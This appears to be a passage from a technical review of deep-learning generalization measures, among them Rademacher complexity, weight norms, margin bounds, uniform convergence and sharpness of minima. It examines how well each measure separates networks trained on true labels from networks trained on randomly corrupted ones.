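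They found several exceptions. A plain fully connected network didn't confine its errors to cats in the first experiment, because it can't tell cats from dogs well even with correct labels. A network stopped early doesn't reproduce the wrong labels because it hasn't fitted them. Ensembles, which take a vote among many models, come closer to the ideal classifier because the vote usually goes to the most common label, which is the true one in most noisy datasets. Some other results, including a few with kernel classifiers, also deviated slightly from the prediction. The formula 0.9p is therefore only a rough guide, and an experimenter should measure each network's test error.

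Their second conjecture is that two networks of the same kind, trained on separate halves of the data, agree on a share of new images that is close to each network's accuracy. This held approximately for image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and for decision trees on 92 smaller tasks. Agreement therefore gives an estimate of accuracy from unlabelled images, but only of accuracy on labels from the training source. Two copies of the third network in the table would agree on 32.5 percent of images, which matches their accuracy on corrupted labels and is far below their 55 percent accuracy on clean ones.

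### Measures that do not depend on the labels

Some measures fail the test before anyone trains a network. The simplest is the number of weights, which doesn't depend on the labels.

The VC dimension also depends only on the architecture. The corresponding bound for two-class problems, as Valle-Pérez and Louis write it, is

generalization gap ≤ C √( (VC + ln(1/δ)) / m )

where m is the number of training examples and C is a constant. Nothing in the formula depends on the labels, so it gives the same value for any dataset of the same size. It's also large. The two-layer construction of Zhang and colleagues can produce any labels for 50,000 images, so the VC dimension of such a network is at least 50,000. With 50,000 training images the square root is then at least 1, which corresponds to a gap of 100 points before one multiplies by C. A better proof would not help much, because up to a constant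 factor this bound is already the best possible among those that use neither the data nor the training method.

Rademacher complexity takes the images into account. For two classes, write the labels as +1 and −1. Then toss a fair coin for each of the n training images to get random signs σ₁, …, σₙ, and look for the function h in the class whose outputs match the signs best. The Rademacher complexity is the average, over all coin tosses, of the best score:

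R = average over σ of [ max over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ].

Each term σᵢh(xᵢ) is +1 when the function's output matches the coin toss and −1 when it doesn't, so the score is the share of matches minus the share of mismatches. If the class contains only one function, it matches half the tosses on average and R is 0. If the best function in the class matches 75 percent of them on average, R is 0.5. If the class contains a matching function for every possible sequence of tosses, R is 1.

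Measuring Rademacher complexity, R, is almost the same as running the random-label experiment, as Zhang and colleagues note. Their networks fitted random labels perfectly or nearly so with ten classes, and they expect the same with two, so R must be close to 1. The standard theorem bounds the gap between training and test error by R plus a small term that shrinks as the dataset grows. (The theorem uses twice the complexity of the errors, which equals R because errors are counted as 0 or 1 while outputs are −1 or +1.) With R near 1, the bound allows a gap of about 100 percentage points, so it rules out nothing.

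Empirical Rademacher complexity, R, is defined with coin tosses in place of the real labels, so it is the same for CIFAR-10 with true or random labels. R can change when Gaussian noise replaces the images, but this change does not track the generalization gap, which is just as large for photographs with random labels as for noise.

Uniform stability fails for a related reason. It describes the training method rather than the class of networks, and it measures how much replacing one training example can change the result in the worst case. Because it takes the worst case over all datasets, its value does not depend on a particular dataset's labels. Weaker versions of stability do take the data into account, but Zhang and colleagues say researchers have found them hard to use.

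### The class and the learned function

One could object that these measures consider too many networks. An architecture may be able to represent almost any function, while SGD reaches only a small and simple subset. If so, the right thing to measure would be the complexity of that subset, sometimes called the effective capacity.

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue from the random-label experiments that the functions SGD can reach do not form a simple class. If they did, the classical theorems would guarantee a small gap between training and test error for all of them. Random labels force the test error to 90 percent, so the training error would also have to be high, but it is close to zero. The set of reachable functions is therefore rich, as is the full set of functions the network can represent, and no measure of either set as a whole can separate a network trained on true labels from one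 trained on random labels.

Accounts that credit training with finding simple solutions measure the learned function instead, since the two networks are different functions from the same class. Besides the missing theorem, Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the simplicity of a single function depends on how one describes it. Each function of the form sin(αx) has only one adjustable number, which looks as simple as possible, yet the class of all such functions has infinite VC dimension. Conversely, a small class gets the full benefit of the classical theorems even if all its functions are complicated.

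There are theorems in which the bound depends on the learned function, and one of them shows exactly what is at stake. Before seeing the data, assign each function h a probability P(h), with the probabilities summing to 1. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every function with zero training error satisfies

test error ≤ ( ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ) ) / m.

Valle-Pérez and Louis describe the choice of P as a bet on which functions training will find. With two classes, m = 50,000 and δ = 5 percent, the bound is about 4 percent if training finds a function with probability 2⁻³⁰⁰⁰ under P.

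With random labels, P almost always gives the learned function a tiny probability. There are 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign two labels to 50,000 images, and each needs a different function to fit it. Since the probabilities sum to 1, at most 2⁴⁹⁹⁹⁰ functions can have a probability of 2⁻⁴⁹⁹⁹⁰ or more, which covers fewer than one labelling in a thousand. For all the others, the error bound is at least 69 percent, worse than guessing between two classes. This counting argument holds for any P, so a measure of this kind passes the random-label half of the test. Whether it also gives a low value on true labels depends on P, and a poor choice makes the bound vacuous there too.

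Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that some bounds for individual networks, such as those based on compression, are far from vacuous. But such a bound is tight only if the functions that fit real data have high probability under P. They see a remaining gap in the explanation because the theorem gives no reason to expect this, so it has to come from an assumption about real datasets, for instance that photographs contain a lot of regular structure. They treat bounds based on norms and margins as statements about a class of networks, since the trained weights are used to pick out a set of networks with similarly small norms. They add that such bounds are typically vacuous for networks that fit their data perfectly. Their objection is to the bounds as explanations, and a measure computed from the learned function can still separate true from random labels, which has to be tested by experiment.

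### Controls for a fair test

A network with random labels usually trains for longer than one with true labels, and this alone can change a measure. Weights tend to grow during training, so their norm may be larger after a longer run even if it is unrelated to the generalization gap. Comparing the networks after the same number of epochs doesn't solve this, because the random-label network may not have fitted its data by then. Loftus therefore compared networks at the same training loss and found that the weight spectra differed between real and shuffled labels throughout training. Jiang and colleagues likewise trained each network until its loss reached a fixed threshold. Networks at the same loss will still have trained for different numbers of steps, so a careful experimenter would also check whether the difference remains between runs of equal length.

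The stopping rule should be the same for every network because many measures keep changing after a network has fitted its training set. Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on Fashion-MNIST. With Adam, the network reached 100 percent training accuracy at about epoch 114, and its path norm kept rising afterwards. With SGD and momentum, it reached 100 percent at about epoch 27, and its path norm then slowly declined. The two networks' test errors were similar in scale. Zhang and Louis recommend comparing networks at a matched point, such as the first epoch with 100 percent training accuracy, and reporting how the measure drifts after it. Networks that never reach the matched point need separate treatment because a high training error makes the generalization gap smaller.

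Each setting also needs several runs with different random seeds, which determine the starting weights and the order of the images. Ideally, the choice of corrupted images and their new labels varies too. *Semantic Space Search Trajectory Networks* (2026), which compares training paths under true and shuffled labels, used 20 runs. Test error also has sampling noise. At an error of 45 percent, a test set of 10,000 images gives a standard error of about half a point, so networks whose errors differ by less than a point are effectively tied. Dziugaite and colleagues discard sets of comparisons in which too many of the differences in error are smaller than this noise. Corruption levels 25 points apart avoid this problem because they separate the clean test errors by about 22 points if the network reproduces the label noise.

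The last control is to fix the conversion from the measure to an error rate beforehand, on other networks or another dataset. Without it, a match in size is not evidence, because any measure that rises with corruption can be made to match the test errors exactly by fitting a curve afterwards. Jiang and colleagues make a related criticism of an earlier study of margins, where some measures had parameters that were learned from the same models being studied. Bounds avoid the problem because they are already stated as error rates, provided that nobody drops or adjusts their constants after seeing the results.

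## Do norms and margins survive random labels?

A weight norm depends on the trained weights, so unlike a parameter count, it can change with the labels. Two studies in 2017 found that norms, once divided by the margin, separate networks trained on true labels from networks trained on random ones. Later experiments showed that this result depends heavily on the training settings.

### Four ways to measure the weights

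Let W₁, …, W_L be the weight matrices of a network with L layers. The Frobenius norm of a layer is

‖W‖_F = √( sum of w² over all weights w in W ).

For inputs x to the layer, its spectral norm is

‖W‖₂ = max over x of ‖Wx‖ / ‖x‖.

Researchers often multiply the norms of a network's layers to get one number for the whole network. The product of the spectral norms limits how far the outputs can move when the input moves by a given distance, because a ReLU unit never enlarges the difference between two inputs.

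One version of the path norm squares the product of the weights along each path before adding:

path norm = √( sum over all paths of (w₁ × w₂ × … × w_L)² ).

A large network has too many paths to list, but one can compute its path norm by squaring every weight, feeding in an input of all ones, adding up the outputs and taking the square root.

The distance from initialisation compares the trained weights with the random starting weights W₁⁰, …, W_L⁰:

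distance = √( ‖W₁ − W₁⁰‖_F² + … + ‖W_L − W_L⁰‖_F² ).

Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden units and one output. The first input feeds the first hidden unit with weight 3, the second input feeds the second unit with weight 4, and the cross-connections are zero. The output adds the hidden units with weights 1 and 2. The layers' Frobenius norms are 5 and 2.24, and their product is 11.2. The spectral norms are 4 and 2.24, and their product is 8.9. The two paths with nonzero weights contribute 3 and 8, so the path norm is √(9 + 64), or 8.5. The layer rescaling that inflates the plain sum of squared weights leaves these three measures unchanged, but it does change the distance from initialisation.

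### Why a norm needs a margin

Doubling only the two output weights doubles both products and the path norm. It also doubles the network's scores, so the predictions and the test error don't change.

Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, approaches zero only as the gaps between scores grow without limit. SGD can therefore keep lowering the loss by making the weights larger, even after the network classifies every training image correctly. Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that comparing raw norms between optimizers is meaningless.

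Dividing by the margin solves this, because doubling the last layer doubles the margin too. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that, conversely, a bound that used the margin without any norm would not be valid, because rescaling the weights can make the margin arbitrarily large.

Each training image has its own margin, so the whole set needs a single representative value. The smallest margin is a poor choice because one odd image can determine it. In their main comparison, Neyshabur and colleagues used a value that 5 percent of the images were allowed to fall below. Cut-offs between 0.1 and 10 percent gave similar results.

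### The two tests of 2017

Neyshabur and colleagues trained VGG networks on CIFAR-10 subsets of increasing size, once with true labels and once with random ones. Every network reached zero training error. They then computed four measures, each divided by the margin: the product of Frobenius norms, the product of spectral norms, and two versions of the path norm, one using absolute values and the other squares.

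The researchers had predicted that the measures would be higher for random labels than for true ones, and that with random labels they would grow almost in proportion to the number of images, because the network has to memorize each label separately. With true labels, an extra image should raise the measures only slightly, because the network has already learned most of the pattern. All four measures were higher for random labels at every subset size, and the difference widened as the subsets grew, most clearly for the Frobenius product and the squared path norm.

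In a second experiment, the researchers trained networks on the same 10,000 correctly labeled images plus a varying number of randomly labeled ones, which they called a confusion set. All the networks classified the 10,000 images correctly, but test error and the norms both rose with the size of the confusion set.

The same paper also found a case where the norms fail to track generalization. Among two-layer networks on MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough to fit the training set, and wider networks generalized better. The norms fell with width up to 128 units. Beyond that, the Frobenius product and the path norm with absolute values rose, although test error did not. The squared path norm kept falling, but its bound also contains the number of hidden units, and with that factor it fails too.

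Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, looked at the margins of all the training images instead of a single cut-off. They proved a bound of roughly this form, leaving out logarithms and a small term for the chance of failure:

test error ≤ share of training images with margin below γ + ‖X‖ R / (γ n).

Here n is the number of training images, ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of all their squared pixel values, and γ is any positive margin one cares to choose. R is the spectral complexity:

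R = (s₁ × … × s_L) × ( (b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (b_L/s_L)^(2/3) )^(3/2),

where sᵢ is the spectral norm of layer i. To get bᵢ, one takes the length of each unit's vector of incoming weights and adds these lengths over the layer. (The theorem also allows one to subtract a fixed reference network from the weights first, but for AlexNet the reference was zero.)

One way to compare two networks using the bound is to divide each image's margin by R‖X‖/n and plot the distribution of the results. If one network's distribution lies to the right of the other's, its bound is lower.

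Bartlett and colleagues compared the margins of AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10 with true labels and with random labels. They used the same settings for both runs, with plain SGD, a learning rate of 0.01 and no regularisation. The raw margins of the two networks had similar distributions, but after normalisation the random-label margins were much closer to zero. The normalised margins also stabilised during training while the weights kept growing, so they avoid the raw norm's dependence on training time.

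The researchers also compared margins across datasets. MNIST, an easy task, had much larger margins than CIFAR-10, while MNIST with random labels had slightly smaller margins than CIFAR-10 with random labels. CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of photographs as CIFAR-10 but a hundred classes, had margins about as small as those of CIFAR-10 with random labels. The researchers consider this consistent with the large test error on CIFAR-100. But this comparison is less reassuring than the others, because AlexNet presumably learned something about the hundred classes and nothing from the random labels.

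*Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021) reports the same separation and offers a reason for it. Networks trained on true and on random labels can reach a similar loss. With true labels the loss falls because the classes move apart, which increases the normalised margin, whereas a network trained on random labels can only lower it by making its weights larger.

### Margins inside the network

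The margins in both 2017 studies come from the network's final scores. In *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018), Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues also measured margins at the hidden layers. The margin at a layer is the distance an image's internal representation would have to move before two classes tied. Nobody can compute that distance exactly for a deep network, so they approximated it by dividing the difference between the two classes' scores by the length of that difference's gradient. They then divided by a measure of how spread out the representations at that layer are, because rescaling the layers would otherwise change the result.

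Five statistics per layer, such as the median and the quartiles, summarised each network's margins at the input and three hidden layers. A linear regression on the logarithms of these 20 numbers predicted the generalization gap. On 216 convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, the regression explained 90 percent of the variation in the gap among networks held out of the fit, compared with 70 percent for the same kind of regression on the normalised margins of Bartlett and colleagues. On 324 residual networks for CIFAR-100, it explained 96 percent.

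Corrupted labels played only a small part in the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments. The paper says its pool includes networks trained with 20 percent corrupted labels, but it did not test a series of increasing rates. The number of these networks is unclear, because the published list of settings multiplies out to all 216 networks without an entry for corruption. The paper plots one of them, which had 55.2 percent test accuracy. Its hidden-layer margins were smaller than those of a network with 85.1 percent accuracy, as expected, but its input-layer margins were slightly larger. The predictor's high scores therefore describe ordinary variation in training settings and do not show how it would rank networks at 10, 30 and 50 percent corruption.

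### Networks with chosen margins

In all these studies, the researchers measured the margins that the optimizer produced. Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022) set the margins themselves in *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*. They scaled all inputs to the same length, used a loss that pushed each image's margin toward a target value, and rescaled every layer to a fixed Frobenius norm after each training step.

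In one experiment, researchers trained pairs of fully connected networks on 1,000 MNIST images, one with true labels and one with random labels. Without the constraint on the weights, the true-label network again had the larger normalised margins, with 81 percent test accuracy, even though the random-label network was trained toward a raw margin ten times as large. With the constraint, and a target margin a hundred times as large for the random labels, the random-label network had the larger normalised margins, but its test accuracy was 10 percent.

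This does not contradict the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues. Any valid bound is vacuous for the random-label network, and the true-label network has an even higher bound because its normalised margins are smaller, although its real error is 19 percent. The theorem does not guarantee that two vacuous bounds will rank the networks correctly. The correct ranking in 2017 was due to the solutions SGD finds by default.

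A second pair of networks fitted the same 500 correctly labeled MNIST images with the same target, but one of them also had to fit 1,000 randomly labeled images. Their Frobenius-normalised margins on the 500 shared images were nearly equal, yet test accuracy was 81 percent without the random labels and 35 percent with them. The confusion-set experiment was similar, except that the norms rose there, while here the constraint on the weights prevented them from rising. Anyone who computes margins only on the clean part of a corrupted dataset could completely miss this drop in accuracy.

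Farhang and colleagues also found conditions in which the margin predicts test accuracy well. They trained two-layer networks on 1,000 MNIST images in three ways: varying the scale of the starting weights, varying the target margin, or controlling the normalised margin directly. Test accuracy rose with the Frobenius-normalised margin under all three methods, and the relationship was nearly the same for each. Among networks that learn the same correct labels, a larger normalised margin therefore seems to improve predictions, but a large margin does not guarantee that a network will generalise.

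### The learning rate can reverse the trend

Reversing the margins took a deliberate intervention, but Zhang and Louis obtained a reversal by changing an ordinary setting. They trained ResNet-50 on 10,000 images from a two-class version of Fashion-MNIST and raised the label corruption rate step by step.

Zhang and Louis tracked the path norm, which many researchers regard as the strongest of the norm measures. With SGD and momentum at a learning rate of 0.1, the path norm was close to zero and rose steadily with corruption. At a learning rate of 0.001, it was between 10,000 and 100,000 and fell steadily with corruption. Under Adam, changing the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 also reversed the trend. They call such changes small, though the hundredfold change under SGD is not very small. The tenfold change under Adam is well within the range people routinely try.

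This weakens the 2017 result without refuting it. Neyshabur and colleagues compared true with fully random labels on a different architecture, and their norms ranked the two correctly every time. Testing ResNet-50 at only the higher SGD learning rate would also have given a positive result. Path norms can track label noise, but a positive result at one learning rate is no evidence that they will do so at another.

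Zhang and Louis think the cause is that different training settings select different solutions, whose norms follow different patterns. They support this with linear regression, where the mathematics is tractable. Suppose there are more weights than examples and, among the many exact fits, the training method picks the one with the smallest ℓ_p norm, (Σ|w|^p)^(1/p), for some p between 1 and 2. As the number of examples grows, a different norm of that solution, ℓ_r, changes steadily if r is less than 2(p − 1) and levels off if r is greater. For example, the sum of absolute weights (r = 1) keeps changing if training picks the solution with p = 2, where the threshold is 2, but levels off if it picks the solution with p = 1.2, where the threshold is 0.4.

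Zhang and Louis suggest by analogy that the optimizer and learning rate may shift this preference in a deep network, but they have not proved it. Their linear result also concerns the number of examples, so applying it to label corruption takes a further step. They suggest that norms also drift late in training because larger scores still reduce the cross-entropy loss after a network has fitted its data, and Adam increases those scores more than SGD does.

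Norms can provably grow without any change in the network's predictions. Many modern networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through them, so multiplying the weights before such a layer by a constant has no effect on the output. For a network with this property throughout, Zhang and Louis show that ordinary training with weight decay is equivalent to training with an exponentially rising learning rate and a suitably adjusted weight decay. The two runs compute the same function at every step, but after t steps the weights of the second are larger by a factor of α⁻ᵗ, where α is a number slightly below 1. With α = 0.9999, the weights after 100,000 steps are about 22,000 times as large. Dividing the norm by the margin does not help, because the outputs, and therefore the margin, are the same in both runs.

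Optimizers, learning rates and batch sizes affect which function a network learns, so a measure that ignored them would miss real differences. Zhang and Louis accept that a measure should respond when the learned function changes. They object to measures that swing widely while the test error and predictions stay essentially the same.

The label sweeps answer the objection more simply, because each sweep fixes the optimizer and learning rate and changes only the labels. With SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, path norm fell as the labels got worse. It should have risen if it tracked generalization error, and sensitivity to the learning rate can't explain the fall because the learning rate didn't change.

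### More data, larger norms

The label tests hold the number of training images fixed. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, varied that number and kept the labels correct. They trained fully connected networks with layers of 1,024 units on MNIST, using SGD with a batch size of 1, and stopped when 99 percent of the training images had a margin of at least 10. Because of this stopping rule, differences in margin cannot account for the results.

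| Quantity | Change with the number of training images m | After a tenfold increase in m |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | m^(−0.43) | about 0.37 times as large |
| Distance from initialisation | at least m^(0.4) | at least 2.5 times as large |
| Product of spectral norms | about m | about 10 times as large |
| The bound of Bartlett and colleagues | at least m^(0.68) | at least 4.8 times as large |

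The bound grows with the number of training images, even though that number is in its denominator, because the norms in the numerator grow faster. A closely related bound by Neyshabur and two co-authors also grows. By either bound, a network trained on more correct labels looks worse, much as one trained on more random labels does.

The results depend heavily on batch size. With batches of 32, the bounds fell with training-set size m as m^(−0.23), while the test error fell faster, as m^(−0.44). At a fixed training-set size, smaller batches lowered the test error slightly but raised the bounds about a hundredfold. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that small batches add noise to the weight updates, which lengthens the path from the starting weights without harming the predictions.

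Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) argue that a satisfactory bound would be small, follow the effect of width and depth, apply to the network as trained, rise with the share of randomly flipped labels, and shrink with more data as fast as the error does. They know of no bound that does all five, and they blame uniform convergence, the proof method that nearly all these bounds share. A uniform convergence theorem guarantees that training and test error are close for every network in some class at once. Researchers usually define the class by a limit on the norms.

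Nagarajan and Kolter's argument goes beyond norms. They constructed cases where the guarantee is vacuous even after shrinking the class as far as possible, to only the networks that training produces, all of which have a small test error. In one case, the data are points in 1,000 dimensions, with one class on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.1. A wide two-layer ReLU network learns to separate the classes, and its test error falls as the dataset grows. Moving every training point straight across to the other sphere and giving it that sphere's label produces an ordinary sample with correct labels, yet the network misclassifies every point in it.

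A uniform guarantee has to cover this combination of network and dataset, so it must allow for a gap of nearly 100 percentage points. It may ignore a small fraction of datasets, but every trained network has its own bad dataset, and together these make up too large a fraction to ignore. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has tiny irregularities around the training points. These irregularities rarely affect new data, but they make the guarantee too loose to be useful. The proof covers two-sided guarantees, which limit the difference between training and test error in both directions. It does not rule out useful guarantees for networks trained with explicit regularisation.

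Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied that the method can still help if one applies it to a different predictor. Let h be the trained predictor and q a stand-in that behaves much like it. Then

gap of h = (test error of h − test error of q) + (gap of q) + (training error of q − training error of h).

Only the middle term needs uniform convergence, and one can choose q from a class where the guarantee is tight. The other two terms require separate arguments.

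Negrea and colleagues' first example is linear regression with more weights than data points, where the predictor fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts well. They prove that no class containing this predictor has a gap that shrinks uniformly to zero. For q, they use the predictor that the same method would produce from the same inputs if the labels had no noise. This predictor does not fit the noise, so its training error is about as large as the noise, and its gap is small. In a second example, modelled on one of Nagarajan and Kolter's, they get a suitable q by discarding only a few bits of information about the training set.

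The reply concedes the original point about the trained predictor, and the norms still grow with the size of the dataset. The reply also doesn't provide a measure that is computable for an ordinary network. The stand-in in the regression example requires noise-free labels, which an experimenter has only if they added the noise themselves.

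## Does memorisation show up as a sharp minimum?

Sharpness, unlike a norm, depends on how the training loss behaves around the trained weights. Training ends near a minimum, a point where no small change to the weights lowers the loss, and the minimum is flat if the loss stays low over a wide region around it. In the 1990s Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that networks in flat minima should generalize well. Rounding the weights coarsely in a flat region doesn't spoil the fit, so the network takes few bits to describe. Fitting 50,000 random labels from ten classes means storing about 166,000 bits in the weights, so by this argument a network that has memorised them should end in a sharp minimum.

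### Worst case, average and curvature

Write L(w) for the training loss at weights w. Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise in loss within a distance ρ of the trained weights:

max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) − L(w).

An alternative is to add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight and take the average loss.

For small perturbations, both quantities depend on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its top eigenvalue is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, and its trace is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. At a minimum of the loss, the worst-case rise is about ½ρ² times the top eigenvalue, and the average rise is about ½σ² times the trace.

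The trace and top eigenvalue of the Hessian can rank the flatness of two minima differently. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) shows this for Himmelblau's function, which has two variables and four minima, each with value zero. One minimum has a trace of 108 and a top eigenvalue of 82.3. Another has a trace of 145.4 and a top eigenvalue of 80.6, so it is sharper by the trace but slightly flatter by the eigenvalue.

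Sharpness also depends on the choice of loss. With two classes, if a network gives the labelled class probability p, the curvature of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the score is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at p = 0.9 and about 0.0001 at p = 0.9999. A network can therefore reach a flatter region by becoming more confident in answers it already gives, whether the labels are right or wrong.

### Rescaling two ReLU layers

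In 2017 Laurent Dinh and co-authors raised a more basic objection, which Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2019), in *Normalized Flat Minima*, set out to answer. Take the smallest possible example, a network with one weight in each of two layers that computes w₂ × ReLU(w₁x). Train it on a single example, x = 1 with target 1, using the squared error. The loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)², and at any minimum the trace of the Hessian is

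2(w₁² + w₂²).

With both weights at 1, the trace is 4. Multiplying w₁ by 10 and dividing w₂ by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged for every input but raises the trace to 200. The largest loss within a distance of 0.1 from the weights rises from about 0.02 to about 1. A large enough factor makes the minimum arbitrarily sharp. So a network that generalizes well can look sharper than one that memorised its labels merely because its weights are scaled differently.

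Rescaling can only flatten a minimum so far. In this example, the trace is lowest, at 4, when the two layers are balanced. Comparing networks at their flattest rescaling would therefore remove Dinh's objection, though a harder one, discussed below, would remain.

Neyshabur and colleagues concluded in 2017 that sharpness alone cannot ensure generalization. It has to be balanced against the size of the weights, which can be done using PAC-Bayes theory, but they left open how to combine the two into one number. Tsuzuku and colleagues did so by choosing the noise level separately for each layer. More noise raises the loss, while less noise increases the bound's penalty on large weights. For a layer with weight matrix W, the noise level that best balances these effects gives a term proportional to √(‖W‖_F² × H), where H is that layer's part of the Hessian's trace. They call the sum of these terms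 over the layers matrix-normalised sharpness. In the example above, each layer contributes √(2w₁²w₂²), which is √2 at any minimum, whatever the scale.

One can also rescale a single hidden unit by multiplying its incoming weights by a factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor. Tsuzuku and colleagues give an example with two small matrices whose Frobenius norms are 5.5 and 13.2. Rescaling two hidden units by a factor of ten, in opposite directions, raises the norms to 50 and 86 without changing the function. The product of Frobenius norms from the previous section also rises, from 72 to about 4,300. Tsuzuku and colleagues' final measure, normalised sharpness, therefore uses a separate noise level for each row and column of each matrix.

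Two other measures have the same aim:

- **The Fisher–Rao norm** looks at how quickly the loss on each training example changes as one scales up all the weights by a common factor. It is the square root of the average of that rate squared. In the two-weight network the rate is 2w₁w₂ times the slope of the loss with respect to the output, which no rescaling can change.
- **Relative flatness** uses only the last layer. For each pair of classes, it multiplies the inner product of their weight vectors by the trace of the matching block of the Hessian, and adds up the results. If the weights grow by a factor and the features they act on shrink by the same factor, the two changes cancel.

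The Fisher–Rao norm is zero if a network fits every example so well that the loss no longer changes, however curved the loss is nearby. It is closer to a measure of remaining loss than of curvature.

### Corruption tests from 2019 to 2022

Tsuzuku and colleagues tested their measure directly on corrupted labels. They trained a fully connected network and LeNet (a small convolutional network) on MNIST, and LeNet and a 16-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, with 100 runs for each of the four combinations. For each run they drew the share of random labels from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They used Adam without regularisation so that training accuracy came close to 100 percent even with random labels.

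Normalised sharpness tended to rise with the generalization gap in all four settings. For the Wide ResNets, its correlation with the gap was 0.911, compared with 0.708 for the plain trace of the Hessian. Tsuzuku and colleagues found that in the larger networks with normalisation layers, the unnormalised measures could no longer pick out the networks trained on random labels. The plain trace had worked to some extent in the smaller networks, so the problem with scale also appears in ordinary training, without anyone deliberately rescaling a network.

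However, the comparison changes both the treatment of the weights and the loss. They computed the plain trace on the cross-entropy loss, and normalised sharpness on a modified loss that first brings each image's scores to a standard spread. Without that step a confident network looks flat, as explained above, so some of the improvement from 0.708 to 0.911 may come from the change in loss. They also kept Adam's learning rate at 0.001 throughout. The path norm's trend with corruption reversed when Zhang and Louis changed the learning rate, and the trend for sharpness might also depend on it.

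Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019), in *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, extended the idea of flatness from a point to a path. A module is roughly one layer. They move one module's weights back along a straight line towards their random starting values, keep the rest of the network as trained, and add Gaussian noise along the way. If α is the fraction of the distance that remains and σ is the noise level, the module's criticality is

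the smallest value of α² × (distance from initialisation)² / σ²

for which the average training error stays below a chosen threshold. Suppose a module moved a distance of 10 during training. If it can go nine-tenths of the way back and still tolerate noise of 0.1, its criticality is at most 100. If it cannot move back at all and tolerates noise of only 0.01, its criticality is 1,000,000.

In a ResNet-18, resetting most modules one at a time to their starting weights barely affected the training error, but resetting one particular convolution raised it a lot. The spectrum of a module's weights and the distance they had moved in training were similar for critical and non-critical modules. The sum of the criticalities over all modules enters a PAC-Bayes bound and ranked different architectures by generalization better than earlier measures did. To apply the bound to the trained network itself,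 Chatterji and colleagues had to assume that moving the weights back towards their starting values and adding noise never improves test error. That is plausible for clean data but less safe with wrong labels, since networks often reach a lower test error before they fit the wrong labels.

*Low-Pass Filtering SGD for Recovering Flat Optima* (2022) makes the widest comparison, testing ten measures on ResNet-18 models. One of them, the low-pass filter measure, is the average loss under Gaussian weight noise. One experiment varied the label noise from 0 to 1, and another added Gaussian noise to the input images. Across the levels of label noise, Kendall's tau with the generalization gap was highest for a PAC-Bayes measure, at 0.911, and lowest for the entropy of the network's outputs, at −0.333. This means the PAC-Bayes measure ordered about 96 percent of the pairs correctly, while entropy ordered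 only a third correctly, which is worse than chance.

The low-pass filter measure had the highest correlation when the researchers varied training hyperparameters instead of labels. They also found it robust to noise in the labels and the images, but it did not rank first on corrupted labels. So the ranking of the measures depends on what the experimenter varies.

The relabelling rule in that experiment never assigns the true class, so the training labels should be easier to fit at a noise level of 1 than at 0.9, as with the all-wrong MNIST labels. The error on clean test labels is still higher at 1. A measure that tracks how hard the labels are to fit would therefore fall between 0.9 and 1 and rank some pairs in the wrong order, which would lower its tau score.

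### Sharpness without memorisation

By 2022 the tests mostly supported the link between corrupted labels and sharp minima, at least for well-chosen measures. Mason-Williams and colleagues accept the link but argue that sharpness reflects how complex the learned function is. Memorising random labels requires a complicated function, but so do some tasks that a network solves perfectly.

Their first experiment uses 100 points on two concentric circles, one circle per class, and a small fully connected network. They trained for 300 epochs with correct labels and for 20,000 epochs with 10% to 90% of the labels randomised, which was long enough for the network to fit every point. They repeated each condition from 100 random starts. Both the Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness were much higher with randomised labels than with clean ones, and the boundary between the classes became tight and irregular.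 Despite its name, relative flatness is higher for sharper minima. The networks with randomised labels also trained more than sixty times as long, so this comparison alone does not isolate the effect of the labels.

They then kept the labels correct and moved the inner circle closer to the outer one. All networks classified every training and test point correctly, yet both measures rose as the gap between the circles narrowed. Sharpness can therefore increase without memorisation or a generalization gap. The values were orders of magnitude larger with randomised labels, though, particularly for relative flatness. On this task one could still pick out the networks that had memorised their labels, but only by knowing how sharp a well-generalizing network can be.

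Mason-Williams and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with labels randomised in steps of 20 percent, using five random seeds at each level. Every network reached 100 percent training accuracy.

| Labels randomised | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness | Average change in loss at nearby weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.03 | 33.7 | 0.00001 |
| 20% | 107.8 | 38.6 | 0.26 |
| 40% | 160.7 | 42.1 | 0.42 |
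| 60% | 203.8 | 45.0 | 0.89 |
| 80% | 242.2 | 47.0 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 283.2 | 47.1 | 0.35 |

The Fisher–Rao norm's apparently excellent detection of label noise depends on the researchers' unusual choice to measure sharpness for all networks on the original, correct labels. A network that has learned to call a frog a truck has a large loss on that image when scored against "frog", so it is not at a minimum of the loss on the correct labels.

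If the correctly labelled images contribute almost nothing and each mislabelled image contributes about the same amount, the norm should grow roughly with the square root of the number of wrong labels. Going from 20 to 100 percent wrong labels would then multiply the norm by √5, or about 2.2. The measured factor is 2.6, so the number of images on which the network disagrees with the correct labels accounts for most of the trend. Computing this version of the norm requires the correct labels, and anyone who has them can count those images without computing a gradient.

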